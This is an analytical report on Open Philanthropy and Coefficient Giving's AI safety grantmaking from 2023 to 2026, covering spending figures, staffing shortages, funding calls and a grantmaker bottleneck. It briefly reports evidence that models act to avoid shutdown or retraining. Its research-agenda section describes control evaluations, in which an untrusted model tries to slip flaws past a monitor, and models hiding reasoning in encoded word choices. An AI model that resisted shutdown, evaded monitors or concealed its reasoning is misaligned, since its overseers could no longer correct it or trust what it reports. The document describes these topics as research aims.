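- **Continuous scale:** Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for example by giving partial credit, so that researchers get some warning before an agent can complete the hardest tasks.

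Anyone could apply, including people at companies. Grants would normally be $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years and could cover computing costs. Projects were ineligible if they only tested whether a system refuses harmful requests or if they mainly aimed to build better agents.

This choice of topic reflected what Cotra thought would be useful. In the October discussion, she said well over half the value of the projects her program funded in 2023 would come from evidence of dangerous capabilities and demonstrations of misalignment. Such evidence could influence policy as well as technical research.

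It could also make AI more dangerous. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* acknowledged that better measurement might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their systems faster, but judged the benefits to be larger. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* later objected that at least two awards had gone to professors developing agents. One was a $1,045,620 grant to Princeton University for a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The objection has some force, because applicants had to test at least one agent on their tasks, and Open Philanthropy accepted that this might incidentally improve agent design. But people who build agents are likely to know which tasks are hard for agents.

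Open Philanthropy had made $25 million in grants by the time it closed the benchmark call in July 2024. The awards included $1.7 million for a benchmark of scientific research skills, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* (2024). Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* (2024) records $1,052,500 for measuring how much language models could speed up AI research.

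Open Philanthropy therefore awarded about as much through the call as its whole technical program had given in 2022. A very small team had found these projects by describing what it wanted and inviting proposals, which supports Cotra's view that more staff time would lead to more grants. This result is weaker evidence about the rest of the field, because some applicants may already have been building benchmarks and a call on a different topic might have attracted fewer good proposals.

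Open Philanthropy's other call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, was much broader. It invited randomised trials of workers' productivity, surveys of users, interviews with companies, expert forecasts and other studies. It had closed by May 2024 after funding only $2 million in grants, including a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy had warned from the start that it was more likely to reject these proposals and might need longer to investigate the ones it funded, because they would vary more in how well they served its goals.

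## Why AI safety spending stayed low in 2024

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In March 2025, Berger wrote that this rate of spending "was too slow" and that the organisation should have expanded its support earlier. He said spending had stayed low mainly because Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring qualified senior people and was disappointed with the returns on its past technical grants, and he did not cite a shortage of money.

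### Disappointment with earlier grants

In the review of 2022, Berger attributed low longtermist spending to the size and number of available opportunities. In his account of 2024, he puts more of the blame on Open Philanthropy itself. If a funder underrates technical research, fewer projects will clear its bar, and part of the shortage will result from its own mistake.

Berger thought Open Philanthropy had made roughly this mistake by being too slow to see how progress in AI was changing what technical work could achieve. In 2021, researchers who feared that AI systems might hide their real objectives had little to experiment on. By early 2025, Berger could point to emerging evidence that leading models sometimes act strategically to avoid being turned off or retrained. He called the evidence for such long-predicted risks suggestive but not conclusive. Still, he expected the returns to technical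 work to keep growing as models became capable enough for researchers to test specific predictions and try remedies.

Suppose the bar is 4 units of good per dollar, and a project on deceptive behaviour would have done 2 units per dollar with the models of 2021. If better models raise that to 6, the same proposal clears the bar. Staff who judge it by the results of their old grants will still score it at 2 and turn it down.

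By contrast, Berger found less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess risks before releasing a system, and the US Senate's 2023 forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation. In 2023, Open Philanthropy had put far more staff on AI governance than on technical safety, a division that was easier to defend then, when governments had just begun to act, than in 2024.

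Berger didn't name any of the grants that had disappointed the organisation or estimate how much more it should have spent. He was writing at the start of an expansion, and he noted that nobody knew yet how it would turn out. I still think his admission is strong evidence that staff's opinion of the field had held spending down, because a chief executive has little to gain from inventing such a mistake. It is much weaker evidence about how many good projects went unfunded.

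### Nobody to run the technical program

Cotra said in October 2023 that technical grantmaking could double with more staff. In 2024 she decided to focus more on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Open Philanthropy's external search for a senior person with extensive technical AI safety experience failed. Peter Favaloro, who had worked with Berger on the 2022 analysis of GiveWell's funding, took over the portfolio late in the year.

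Open Philanthropy as a whole grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 in 2024, so it was clearly willing and able to hire, but it couldn't find one particular kind of person. More senior leadership was also unsettled. Berger recalled having several interim leaders at once for part of the year, and Emily Oehlsen, the new president, began overseeing the AI work only in March 2025.

While setting up the new technical team, Favaloro replied to a forum user who had guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker in the area. He agreed that its technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" over the past year or two, and said this was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He had recruited some junior ones and planned to hire more after an open call for applications.

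But Favaloro also said that when his colleagues tried to find out which opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants turned up. If a staff shortage had been the only problem, they should have found a backlog of strong projects waiting for review.

A "shovel-ready" project already has people and a plan, and only needs money. A team of one or two grantmakers has very little time to recruit founders for new projects, so a funder can have too few grantmakers and still find almost no shovel-ready projects worth funding. Staff would also have found fewer good projects than existed if they used the standards that Berger later thought too pessimistic. Favaloro didn't explain how staff had looked for projects.

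Information security is a clearer example of a staffing problem. This work includes protecting an AI model's "weights", the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had recognised the area's importance early on, but that it hadn't had a clear owner inside the organisation in recent years. Without one, nobody has the job of seeking out proposals or arguing for a budget, so spending will be low however many good projects exist. By March 2025 Open Philanthropy had made a number of security grants and planned to put more dedicated effort into the area.

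### Barnes's count from the grants database

In October 2024, five months before Berger's review, Thomas Barnes tried to work out from public records what Open Philanthropy was funding by sorting the technical AI safety grants in its database by topic. He reported $28 million in grants for the year so far, with 68%, or about $19 million, going to evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for all other technical work, and Barnes found that funding for this work had fallen.

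People who replied to him pointed out that grants reach the database after a delay, so a count made in October will miss much of the year. Open Philanthropy closed its benchmark call in July 2024, for example, but Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists an $863,143 award to Princeton University, dated September 2024, for a benchmark of AI research tasks, and a $1,721,079 award to the University of Maryland, dated October, for a cybersecurity benchmark. Both awards probably came out of the call, and anyone counting in early October could easily have missed them.

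By Berger's full-year figures, about $25 million of the roughly $50 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, leaving about $25 million for other technical work. The benchmark figure is about a third higher than in Barnes's count, and the figure for other work is nearly three times as high. The two men may have categorized grants differently, since Barnes counted evaluations in general. Even so, the incomplete database in October made Open Philanthropy look much more narrowly focused on testing models than it was over the whole year.

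Barnes's finding of a decline may still hold in a weaker form. In 2022, the awards from the alignment call and one grant to Redwood Research totaled $25 million, nearly all for work other than benchmarks. In 2024, Open Philanthropy spent about as much on all such work as it had on those two items alone.

The database has another gap besides late publication. Berger wrote that it generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy advises for donors other than Good Ventures, so it gives an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. But much of that money was for work on lead poisoning and other causes unrelated to AI.

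### Putting the figures side by side

People quote very different totals for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending, often because they count different things. An outside count for 2021 comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked its users in *How much will Open Philanthropy grant in their focus area* (2021) to predict the year's grants on risks from advanced AI. The 27 forecasters gave a median of about $50 million, and the actual total was $64.1 million. For 2022, the database entries under the same heading add up to at least 47 grants worth about $72 million. Cotra's estimates for 2022 and 2023 cover only technical work.

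| Year | Amount | What it includes | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $64.1 million | AI risk grants of every kind, including policy | Metaculus |
| 2022 | At least $72 million | AI risk grants of every kind, including policy | Database entries, added up |
| 2022 | About $25 million | Technical AI safety | Cotra |
| 2023, to October | About $25 million | Technical AI safety | Cotra |
| 2024, to October | $28 million | Technical AI safety grants already in the database | Barnes |
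| 2024 | About $50 million | Commitments to technical AI safety research | Berger |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |

A few large grants distort the totals for 2021 and 2022. The grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology made up 61% of the 2021 total, which would be about $25 million without it. In 2022, the alignment call, the MIT grant for research on AI trends and the Redwood grant made up 53% of the total. Funders often commit several years of such funding at once, so a small change in the date of one award can make flat spending look like a sharp rise or fall.

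Cotra's figure for 2022 is hard to reconcile with the database. The alignment call and the Redwood grant already account for her whole $25 million, so it can't also include grants such as the $5.2 million that went to the Center for AI Safety. She may have left out grants that Karnofsky handled, or classed some of these as something other than technical work. On Cotra's figures, technical spending doubled between 2022 and 2024, and half of the 2024 total came from one call for benchmarks. On a broader count of the 2022 grants, it grew much less. On either count, spending in 2024 was low compared with what Berger later thought the field could have used, but not unusually low by Open Philanthropy's own past standards.

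The $168 million figure, which Coefficient Giving published in September 2026, is more than three times Berger's figure for the same year. It covers security and field-building as well as technical research, and that broader scope accounts for at least some of the $118 million difference. Field-building had its own, larger team at Open Philanthropy.

It is unclear whether the $168 million also includes grants for AI policy. Coefficient Giving doesn't mention policy when describing the figure, but the figure comes from a post about its AI and biosecurity work as a whole, which mentions a new head of AI policy in Washington and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If the figure excludes policy, total AI spending in 2024 was more than $168 million; otherwise, less than $168 million went to field-building and security. The figure therefore isn't comparable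 to the 2021 and 2022 totals, which include policy but omit much of the field-building.

Open Philanthropy's running totals offer a rough check on these figures. In May 2024, its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* put the program's total to date at more than 240 grants and $370 million. By March 2025, Open Philanthropy had updated that to more than 310 grants and $450 million. The total therefore grew by about 70 grants and $80 million in ten months, including policy grants, though some of those grants will have been decided before the period began. That growth is in line with $50 million a year for technical research plus a substantial amount for policy. It also suggests that most of the gap between $50 million and $168 million is spending that Open Philanthropy didn't classify as AI risk.

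### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures also announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It still planned to increase its giving in existing areas.

Good Ventures attributed the decision to demands on its leaders' time. Tuna and Moskovitz had added many new areas in a few years, each of which took significant time and energy, and they now wanted a manageable number that they felt more "bought in" on. Good Ventures said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and was not a judgment on the value of the work. It also said that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

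Donors whose attention is scarcer than their money may have to refuse a grant that is excellent value per dollar. Suppose they have 20 hours for unfamiliar work. One $1 million grant would do 8 units of good per dollar but take all 20 hours to understand and defend in public. Four other $1 million grants would each do 6 units per dollar and take 5 hours. Together, the four would do 24 million units of good, compared with 8 million for the first. Berger said in an online post about the change that Open Philanthropy would now have a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, and that program staff would face more constraints on what they could fund.

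Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes in its announcement, so most of the details come from grantees and from arguments online. Several were in animal welfare, such as work on farmed shrimp and wild animals. The ones that people connected with AI safety were:

- research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, often called "digital minds";
- some advocacy on AI policy from the political right in the United States;
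- groups in the "rationality" community, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong;
- programmes that introduce high school students to these subjects.

Berger said Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds research. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone guessed that the change had also cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for this work. The group had raised some replacement money but no long-term commitments.

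None of the exits involved the mainstream technical research behind Berger's $50 million. If Good Ventures kept to its limit of 10% in each focus area, the exits removed less than $17 million, even if the total was as large as $168 million. The direct cuts therefore explain very little of the slow technical spending in 2024.

### The argument over what the exits did

Critics thought the indirect effects were much larger. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted certain ideas and associations. In his view, a funder's exit from a sub-cause should mean that a group loses funding for that work but can still apply for its other projects. He believed that groups with the wrong associations could now get no funding, however cost-effective their work on AI risk was. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he dated the change to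 around mid-2023 or early 2024 and attributed it to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation.

Moskovitz took part in the online discussion and accepted some of this. He thought digital minds research could harm AI safety by encouraging people to believe the worry was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. But he objected when people reduced everything to public relations, and named other limited resources: "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He said he had first tried to be selective, but had found that his impression of a grant when he approved it was a poor guide to whether he would be happy with the outcome. He also wanted to give AI safety more of his attention, and hoped other donors would take on the causes he was leaving.

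Benjamin Todd estimated the effect after helping to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller AI safety funder. He guessed that groups Good Ventures had dropped, or wasn't fully funding for some other reason, had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. He estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as usual in the fund's latest round. Todd said gaps remained even though the fund gave away more than $19 million, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million. These are one person's rough estimates, and they cover some groups that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its bar. But Todd had read the applications, and his estimates suggest that at least some good projects lacked money while Open Philanthropy's technical program was short of grantmakers.

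The angriest dispute was about right-of-centre policy work. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre. The first reply in the forum thread was "This is false", without evidence. Others offered counterexamples, such as grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and to the American Conservative Union for a criminal justice project. Neither grant was for AI work, and the second dated from 2021.

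In late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had indicated it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but that the boundary was fuzzy and very different from what Habryka had described. His team recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, maybe tens of millions, but lacked projects to fund. In years of searching, his team had found only a few that it thought would do enough about catastrophic risks from AI. Habryka replied that the team had little contact with most of the people who could do good work of this kind, and that choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partly to blame.

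I think Habryka has a point, though he named no promising project that had gone without money. Someone who believes the field's largest funder won't support them has good reason not to start a project. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the other donors he advised turned down most of his team's recommendations, so the money he mentioned was less certain than a budget from Good Ventures. A team in his position would see few applications and sincerely conclude that projects were scarce. It would also see few applications if few people on the right cared about these risks.

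Asked whether Open Philanthropy could no longer do what it thought most effective, Berger said staff had always needed to get grants through an overall review, and that he and they would now face somewhat more constraints. Habryka insisted the shift was huge and staff would lose a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed that the share was non-trivial but said whether the shift was huge was a judgement call. In October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to supporting digital minds research again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. He didn't think this was a large change in practice, because by then Open Philanthropy was working with more donors.

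### Groups that didn't want one main donor

Some of the limits on spending came from the grantees. According to Coefficient Giving, many of the strongest AI safety groups want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a group's other donors give it $3 million, Good Ventures can give at most about $3 million, however good the group's plans are and however many grantmakers have time to read them. Open Philanthropy sometimes offered formal matching grants to encourage other donors, since each extra dollar they gave let Good Ventures give about one more. Habryka said that two well-known research groups, ARC and METR, had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, and had taken up a large part of the funding available from other donors.

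This rule matters more as the main funder tries to give more. Before it can double its support for such a group, the group's other donors have to roughly double theirs. Otherwise, it has to find new groups that don't mind depending on it. In March 2025, Berger wrote that it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on risks from AI, and that the answer depended in large part on whether staff could find projects that would spend the money quickly and well.

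## The 2025 request for proposals and the growth in commitments

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited grant applications for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million within five months. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. The results would help answer Berger's open question of whether Open Philanthropy could find enough good AI projects to justify much faster spending by Good Ventures.

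Berger called the $40 million a minimum, and staff could award substantially more if they received enough good applications.

### The terms of the call

The 2021 call for alignment projects offered up to $1 million for at most two years, which suited professors with a particular study in mind. Grants under the 2025 request would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. They could pay for computing, a single project, a new professor's lab, an existing research institute or the founding of a new one, although new organisations faced a higher bar. Open Philanthropy invited applications from experts and from researchers who had barely thought about the topics before.

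Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Staff then asked promising applicants for a research plan, a timeline and a budget. These documents and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but for a larger one staff would also discuss their main doubts with the applicant.

Staff first said they would try to decide within about two months of the application. In a later version of the announcement, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the two months began when staff received the full proposal. The deadline was April 15, but the form stayed open until July 15 for applicants whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Other late applicants faced a high bar and slower replies because most staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

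The call covered 21 research areas in five groups. Staff marked eight areas as favourites.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Find weaknesses in safety measures by having one team attack what another has built |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Learn when language models deceive their developers or the people who rate them |
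| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Predict behaviour without having to understand every detail of a model |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | Clarify the risks, and find new ways to align systems far more capable than people |

Staff set a high bar for both of the alternative approaches and for new kinds of language model that would be easier to understand. They acknowledged that their choice of areas was biased towards subjects they already knew, and did not claim to have chosen the most important ones.

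### What the research would involve

In a separate guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed eligibility rules and suggested projects. One of its favourite areas was "control evaluations", which test whether people could use AI systems safely even if some were secretly trying to sabotage their users. One team designs safeguards for using AI on valuable work, such as having a trusted model check code written by a more capable, untrusted model. A second team decides how the untrusted model will behave and tries to make it cause harm, such as by hiding a flaw in the code, before the first team catches it. Open Philanthropy suggested using this method to test how well human auditors work as a safeguard.

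Another area was "robust unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model, such as facts about viruses that could help someone build a biological weapon. A model may stop answering questions about a subject while still storing the facts in its weights. Suppose researchers try to remove 100 facts, then give an attacker the weights and 80 of the facts to retrain the model on. If the model can then answer questions about the other 20, the method hid the facts without removing them. The guide reported that existing methods failed tests of this kind, so a new method had a clear standard to beat.

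A third area concerned the text that models write while working through a problem. People can read this text to look for signs of bad intentions, but a model might learn to hide information in it. For instance, it could store part of a calculation in the choice between starting with "Sure" and "Alright". Open Philanthropy wanted to know when models develop such codes during training. It also wanted ways to disrupt them, such as paraphrasing the text to remove the code while keeping the ordinary meaning.

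Researchers could run all of these experiments on existing models. This fits Berger's view that returns would be better than in the past because models had become capable enough to test predictions about AI risk.

### What Coefficient Giving reported about the results

In its accounts of 2025, Coefficient Giving did not say how many applications it received, how many people reached the second stage or how many received a grant. As with the 2021 call, outsiders therefore can't calculate a success rate. Coefficient Giving also did not give the total awarded through the call, the largest awards or the average time to a decision.

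Coefficient Giving reported that its total giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Berger wrote that the request for proposals "helped" produce this increase, but the total also includes renewals and other grants made outside it. If the request had awarded the planned $40 million, it would account for about 36% of the $111 million increase.

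Technical giving grew by a factor of 3.1 to 3.9 in 2025, depending on the figure used for 2024. Berger had first put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million, while Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), a job advertisement from that autumn, put it at $40 million.

The job advertisement also provides evidence about unfunded projects. The technical team had three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it lacked the time to investigate them all. It had received substantial interest from researchers throughout the year and wanted to reopen the call, perhaps permanently, if it could hire more people. The growth in giving makes this account more credible than the advertisement alone would.

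Three grantmakers handled more than 200 grants a year, or about 67 grants and $52 million per grantmaker. Open Philanthropy had earlier estimated that a typical investigation took one to three months. At that pace, someone handling one grant at a time would finish 4 to 12 a year, so the team must have run many investigations at once or made them much shorter. Coefficient Giving said it had changed the approval process for the request for proposals so that the team could move faster, and that other teams were considering something similar.

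### Were good projects scarce?

Jake Mendel, who had joined the technical team about a year earlier, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants, and that it believed the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same.

One would expect this if staff time had been the main limit. Suppose 90 proposals arrive and a third of them are good enough to fund. One grantmaker has time to assess 30, picks them roughly at random, and funds 10. Three grantmakers can assess all 90 and fund 30, and the average grant is as good as before. If a shortage of projects had been the limit, the one grantmaker would already have assessed all 90 proposals and funded every good one. Two more grantmakers could then triple the number of grants only by accepting weaker proposals.

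Mendel's comparison has two weaknesses. First, the team was judging the quality of its own recent grants, most of which had not had time to produce results, and it published no numbers. Second, in the same year the organisation hired staff, made more money available, simplified approvals and became more optimistic about technical research. Any of these changes could have increased the number of grants.

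Coefficient Giving put more weight on money in its explanation. It wrote that in early 2025 staff saw that better models had made experiments more useful, and that funding and talent had replaced a lack of good research directions as the main obstacles to progress in technical safety. This describes the field as a whole, in which researchers could be short of money while Open Philanthropy had plenty but was too slow to give it out.

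The result of the call can be reconciled with what Favaloro said when he was setting up the technical team, that his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. He was describing projects that already existed, whereas the call gave researchers a list of problems, examples of suitable experiments and a reason to write a proposal. Mendel wrote that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls, pitching ideas to researchers and encouraging applicants to aim higher.

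In one of Mendel's examples, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. Counting applications before those conversations would have put Gross's demand for funding at $10,000.

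The example also shows why good projects are hard to count. As evidence of success, Mendel cited the company's joining a well-known start-up programme and raising money at a high valuation. This shows that investors were impressed, but it is weak evidence that the grant made AI safer.

### New researchers and established grantees

Another grantmaker, commenting under Mendel's post, credited him with dozens of grants to strong researchers and said that many of those researchers would otherwise not have been working on AI safety. This suggests that the team drew people into the field, though neither grantmaker said how many. The commenter also thought that Open Philanthropy would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory without Mendel, who knew those areas much better than the commenter did.

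Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, won two grants through the call, according to a September 2025 university announcement on Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. Like most of the 2021 recipients, she already held an academic post. Without a list of recipients, outsiders cannot tell how typical she was or how many of the others Open Philanthropy had funded before.

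New applicants could easily have received most of the grants but a minority of the money. The average technical grant in 2025 was a little under $800,000, so a single $20 million renewal would equal about 25 average grants. The job advertisement listed general support for established organisations, such as Redwood Research, as a regular part of the team's work, alongside projects from the request for proposals.

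Another complaint was that the team couldn't recognise some good work. A critic who had spoken with Coefficient Giving's staff three times said the organisation could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers had the necessary technical understanding. The critic thought that hiring one person with that understanding might double the amount of very well-directed money. The critic named no rejected project, but the request for proposals offers some support for the complaint. In it, staff admitted a bias towards areas they knew, and set a high bar for conceptual work and for new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. A high bar would also be reasonable if most proposals in those areas were poor.

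### The other calls

Open Philanthropy had opened its first call for AI governance work in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the six subjects were:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to test models or track computing power;
- detailed government policies;
- safety practices for leading AI companies;
- international cooperation;
- law;
- analysis of how AI might develop and where the dangers lie.

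Anyone from any country could apply. Staff expected the first form to take no more than an hour and aimed to answer everyone within three weeks. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Staff thought smaller projects should ideally go to other funders.

Open Philanthropy would fund any application that met its general bar, either with Good Ventures' money or by recommending it to other donors. More than 20 other philanthropists had said they were interested in such recommendations. Open Philanthropy also explicitly welcomed proposals from across the political spectrum, which mattered because Good Ventures had declined to fund some right-of-centre policy work.

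The team for bringing people into the field also opened two funding calls in 2024. One was for work to increase the number of people able to address the risks of transformative AI, and the other was for programmes and events on global catastrophic risks. The first was still open in December 2025, according to Grantable's *Building Capacity to Address Risks from Transformative AI Grant*. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy launched a call for better ways to test AI capabilities. By then, people could apply for funding for most kinds of AI safety work without already knowing a grantmaker, which had not been true when Cotra ran the technical program almost alone.

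### How much the organisation committed

Coefficient Giving reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | $111 million |
| Everything else in the total | $122 million | $194 million | $72 million |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | $183 million |

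If both sources use the same definitions, technical research accounted for about 60% of the increase. Spending on other work also grew by more than half, so the request for technical proposals explains only part of the growth.

Across all causes, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up from about $650 million in 2024. The increase in the AI total equaled roughly half of this growth. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $200 million, over twice as much as the year before. This leaves roughly $800 million from Good Ventures, up from about $550 million. Coefficient Giving did not say how much of the other donors' money went to AI. Even modest sums could matter to AI safety groups, because many of them want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their funding.

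### Commitments are not yearly spending

A commitment is a promise of money that the recipient may spend over several years. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches ways to make AI systems more trustworthy. The money would expand its technical research team and pay for a governance team and a new internship and fellowship programme, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. Open Philanthropy had already given FAR.AI much smaller support in April.

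The grant averages about $9.6 million a year. If the three years began in September 2025 and FAR.AI spends the money evenly, the two ways of counting give very different results.

| Year | Commitment | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $28.7 million | $3.2 million |
| 2026 | None | $9.6 million |
| 2027 | None | $9.6 million |
| 2028 | None | $6.4 million |

FAR.AI's grant alone made up about 8% of the $351 million, but on this schedule FAR.AI would spend only about a ninth of the grant in 2025.

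When commitments are growing, they rise faster than spending. If recipients spent half of each grant in the year Open Philanthropy promised it and half in the next, and if commitments in 2023 were also $168 million, spending would be $168 million in 2024 and about $260 million in 2025. That is a 54% increase, while commitments more than doubled.

Commitments can also grow because grants get longer. A funder that replaces one-year renewals with three-year ones can triple its commitments in a year without finding any new projects, and its staff will have fewer renewals to assess in the next two years. Coefficient Giving didn't report whether its average AI grant became longer in 2025. Longer renewals are unlikely to explain most of the growth in technical research, given the 200-odd technical grants, but they could explain more of the growth in field-building and security.

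### New leadership and the question of faster spending

Emily Oehlsen began overseeing the AI work in March 2025, while the technical call was open. She had joined Open Philanthropy in 2021 and came from the global health and wellbeing side, where she had overseen the allocation of more than $900 million. She had also led biosecurity since mid-2024. Muehlhauser led the AI governance team, Favaloro led technical safety, and Rose led field-building. The AI teams had a permanent senior leader as well as permanent heads for the first time since Karnofsky left.

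Some people who had shaped the organisation's thinking about AI left during the year, including Cotra and the researchers Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. Berger said that Coefficient Giving increasingly needed researchers who could turn broad ideas about AI into funding plans. He wrote that it takes much more work to get from a theoretical paper on using AI to do safety research to a list of grants.

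When he worked on global health, Berger doubted that reducing AI risk was as important or tractable as many of his colleagues thought, and for several years he half-expected progress in AI to slow down. By early 2026 he saw continued fast progress as the default. By then, Claire Zabel was leading a team to prepare for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

These changes weakened the case for saving money for later. Karnofsky had argued in 2023 that it might do more good in a "crunch time", when people would know better what to fund. If transformative AI is only a few years away, that period could already be close.

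A rough calculation suggests that Coefficient Giving was not spending down quickly in 2025. In 2024, a forum reader guessed that Open Philanthropy could draw on more than $20 billion. If catastrophic risks eventually receive 30% to 50% of $20 billion, as Karnofsky assumed, his 20-year schedule allows about $480 million to $800 million a year. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building, and $65 million to biosecurity. These commitments total $416 million, and grants for AI policy might raise the total to the bottom of the range. The true range was probably higher, because Good Ventures' assets had grown since the end of 2023.

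Even after more than doubling its AI commitments, Open Philanthropy was probably not spending faster than it would under a plan to make the money last 20 years. Someone who expected transformative AI within five years could reasonably complain that this was too slow. Berger did not publish a formal answer to his question about advising Good Ventures to speed up, but in March 2026 he wrote that Good Ventures was eager to accelerate its giving.

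### The search for founders

In late 2025, the AI governance team began hiring recruiters to find people who could found missing organisations. Muehlhauser thought that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project behind them. He gave examples such as:

- policy advice in important countries that AI safety groups had neglected;
- software to help AI companies notice and block attempts to steal a model's weights;
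- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use;
- technology for checking whether countries are keeping to a treaty on AI.

He said this was mainly because Coefficient Giving and other funders received no promising applications for most such activities. His team would therefore create more projects itself, adjusting each plan to suit the founder's strengths and views. It had done this several times, and he thought the results were excellent.

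The technical team had more promising proposals than it could investigate, but his governance team had run an open call for over a year and still lacked good proposals for most of what it wanted.

The terms of the governance call may be part of the reason. Staff preferred researchers with a good track record who worked with an established institution, and they discouraged applications to start organisations with broad aims. These preferences were sensible ways to reduce the risk of failure, but they gave would-be founders little reason to apply. The technical call, by contrast, had listed new research organisations as eligible for funding.

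There may also have been few people who could found such projects. Building software to protect model weights requires someone who understands both security and how AI companies work, and those companies can pay far more than a nonprofit can. Muehlhauser assumed in his plan that such people existed and that a recruiter could persuade some of them to change jobs. Coefficient Giving offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for the recruiting role, because Muehlhauser expected finding enough qualified recruiters to be the main difficulty.

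## The 2026 expansion and the dispute over grantmaker capacity

By the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for grantmakers as well as founders. On May 13, Muehlhauser published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in which he invited people to apply for jobs on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, and that very few people could find and vet projects for them.

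Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". When a strong candidate turned down an offer, the job often went unfilled, and hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned.

### How many grantmakers does $1 billion need?

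Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures' money. The number of grantmakers needed depends on how much money each one handles.

| Yearly grants per grantmaker | Where the figure comes from | Grantmakers needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Average in the hiring announcement | 100 |
| $30 million | Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new hire | 33 |
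| $52 million | The technical team in 2025 | 19 |
| $100 million | Muehlhauser's higher figure | 10 |

The lowest figure comes from Coefficient Giving's announcement of the same hiring round, for more than 10 grantmakers and senior generalists. The organisation put the average at "$10M+" a year and said many grantmakers moved far more, some over $50 million in their first year. Its $1 billion included biosecurity grants, while Muehlhauser's covered only AI.

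So the same budget could require 10 grantmakers or 100. A funder with too few can hire more or have each one grant more money.

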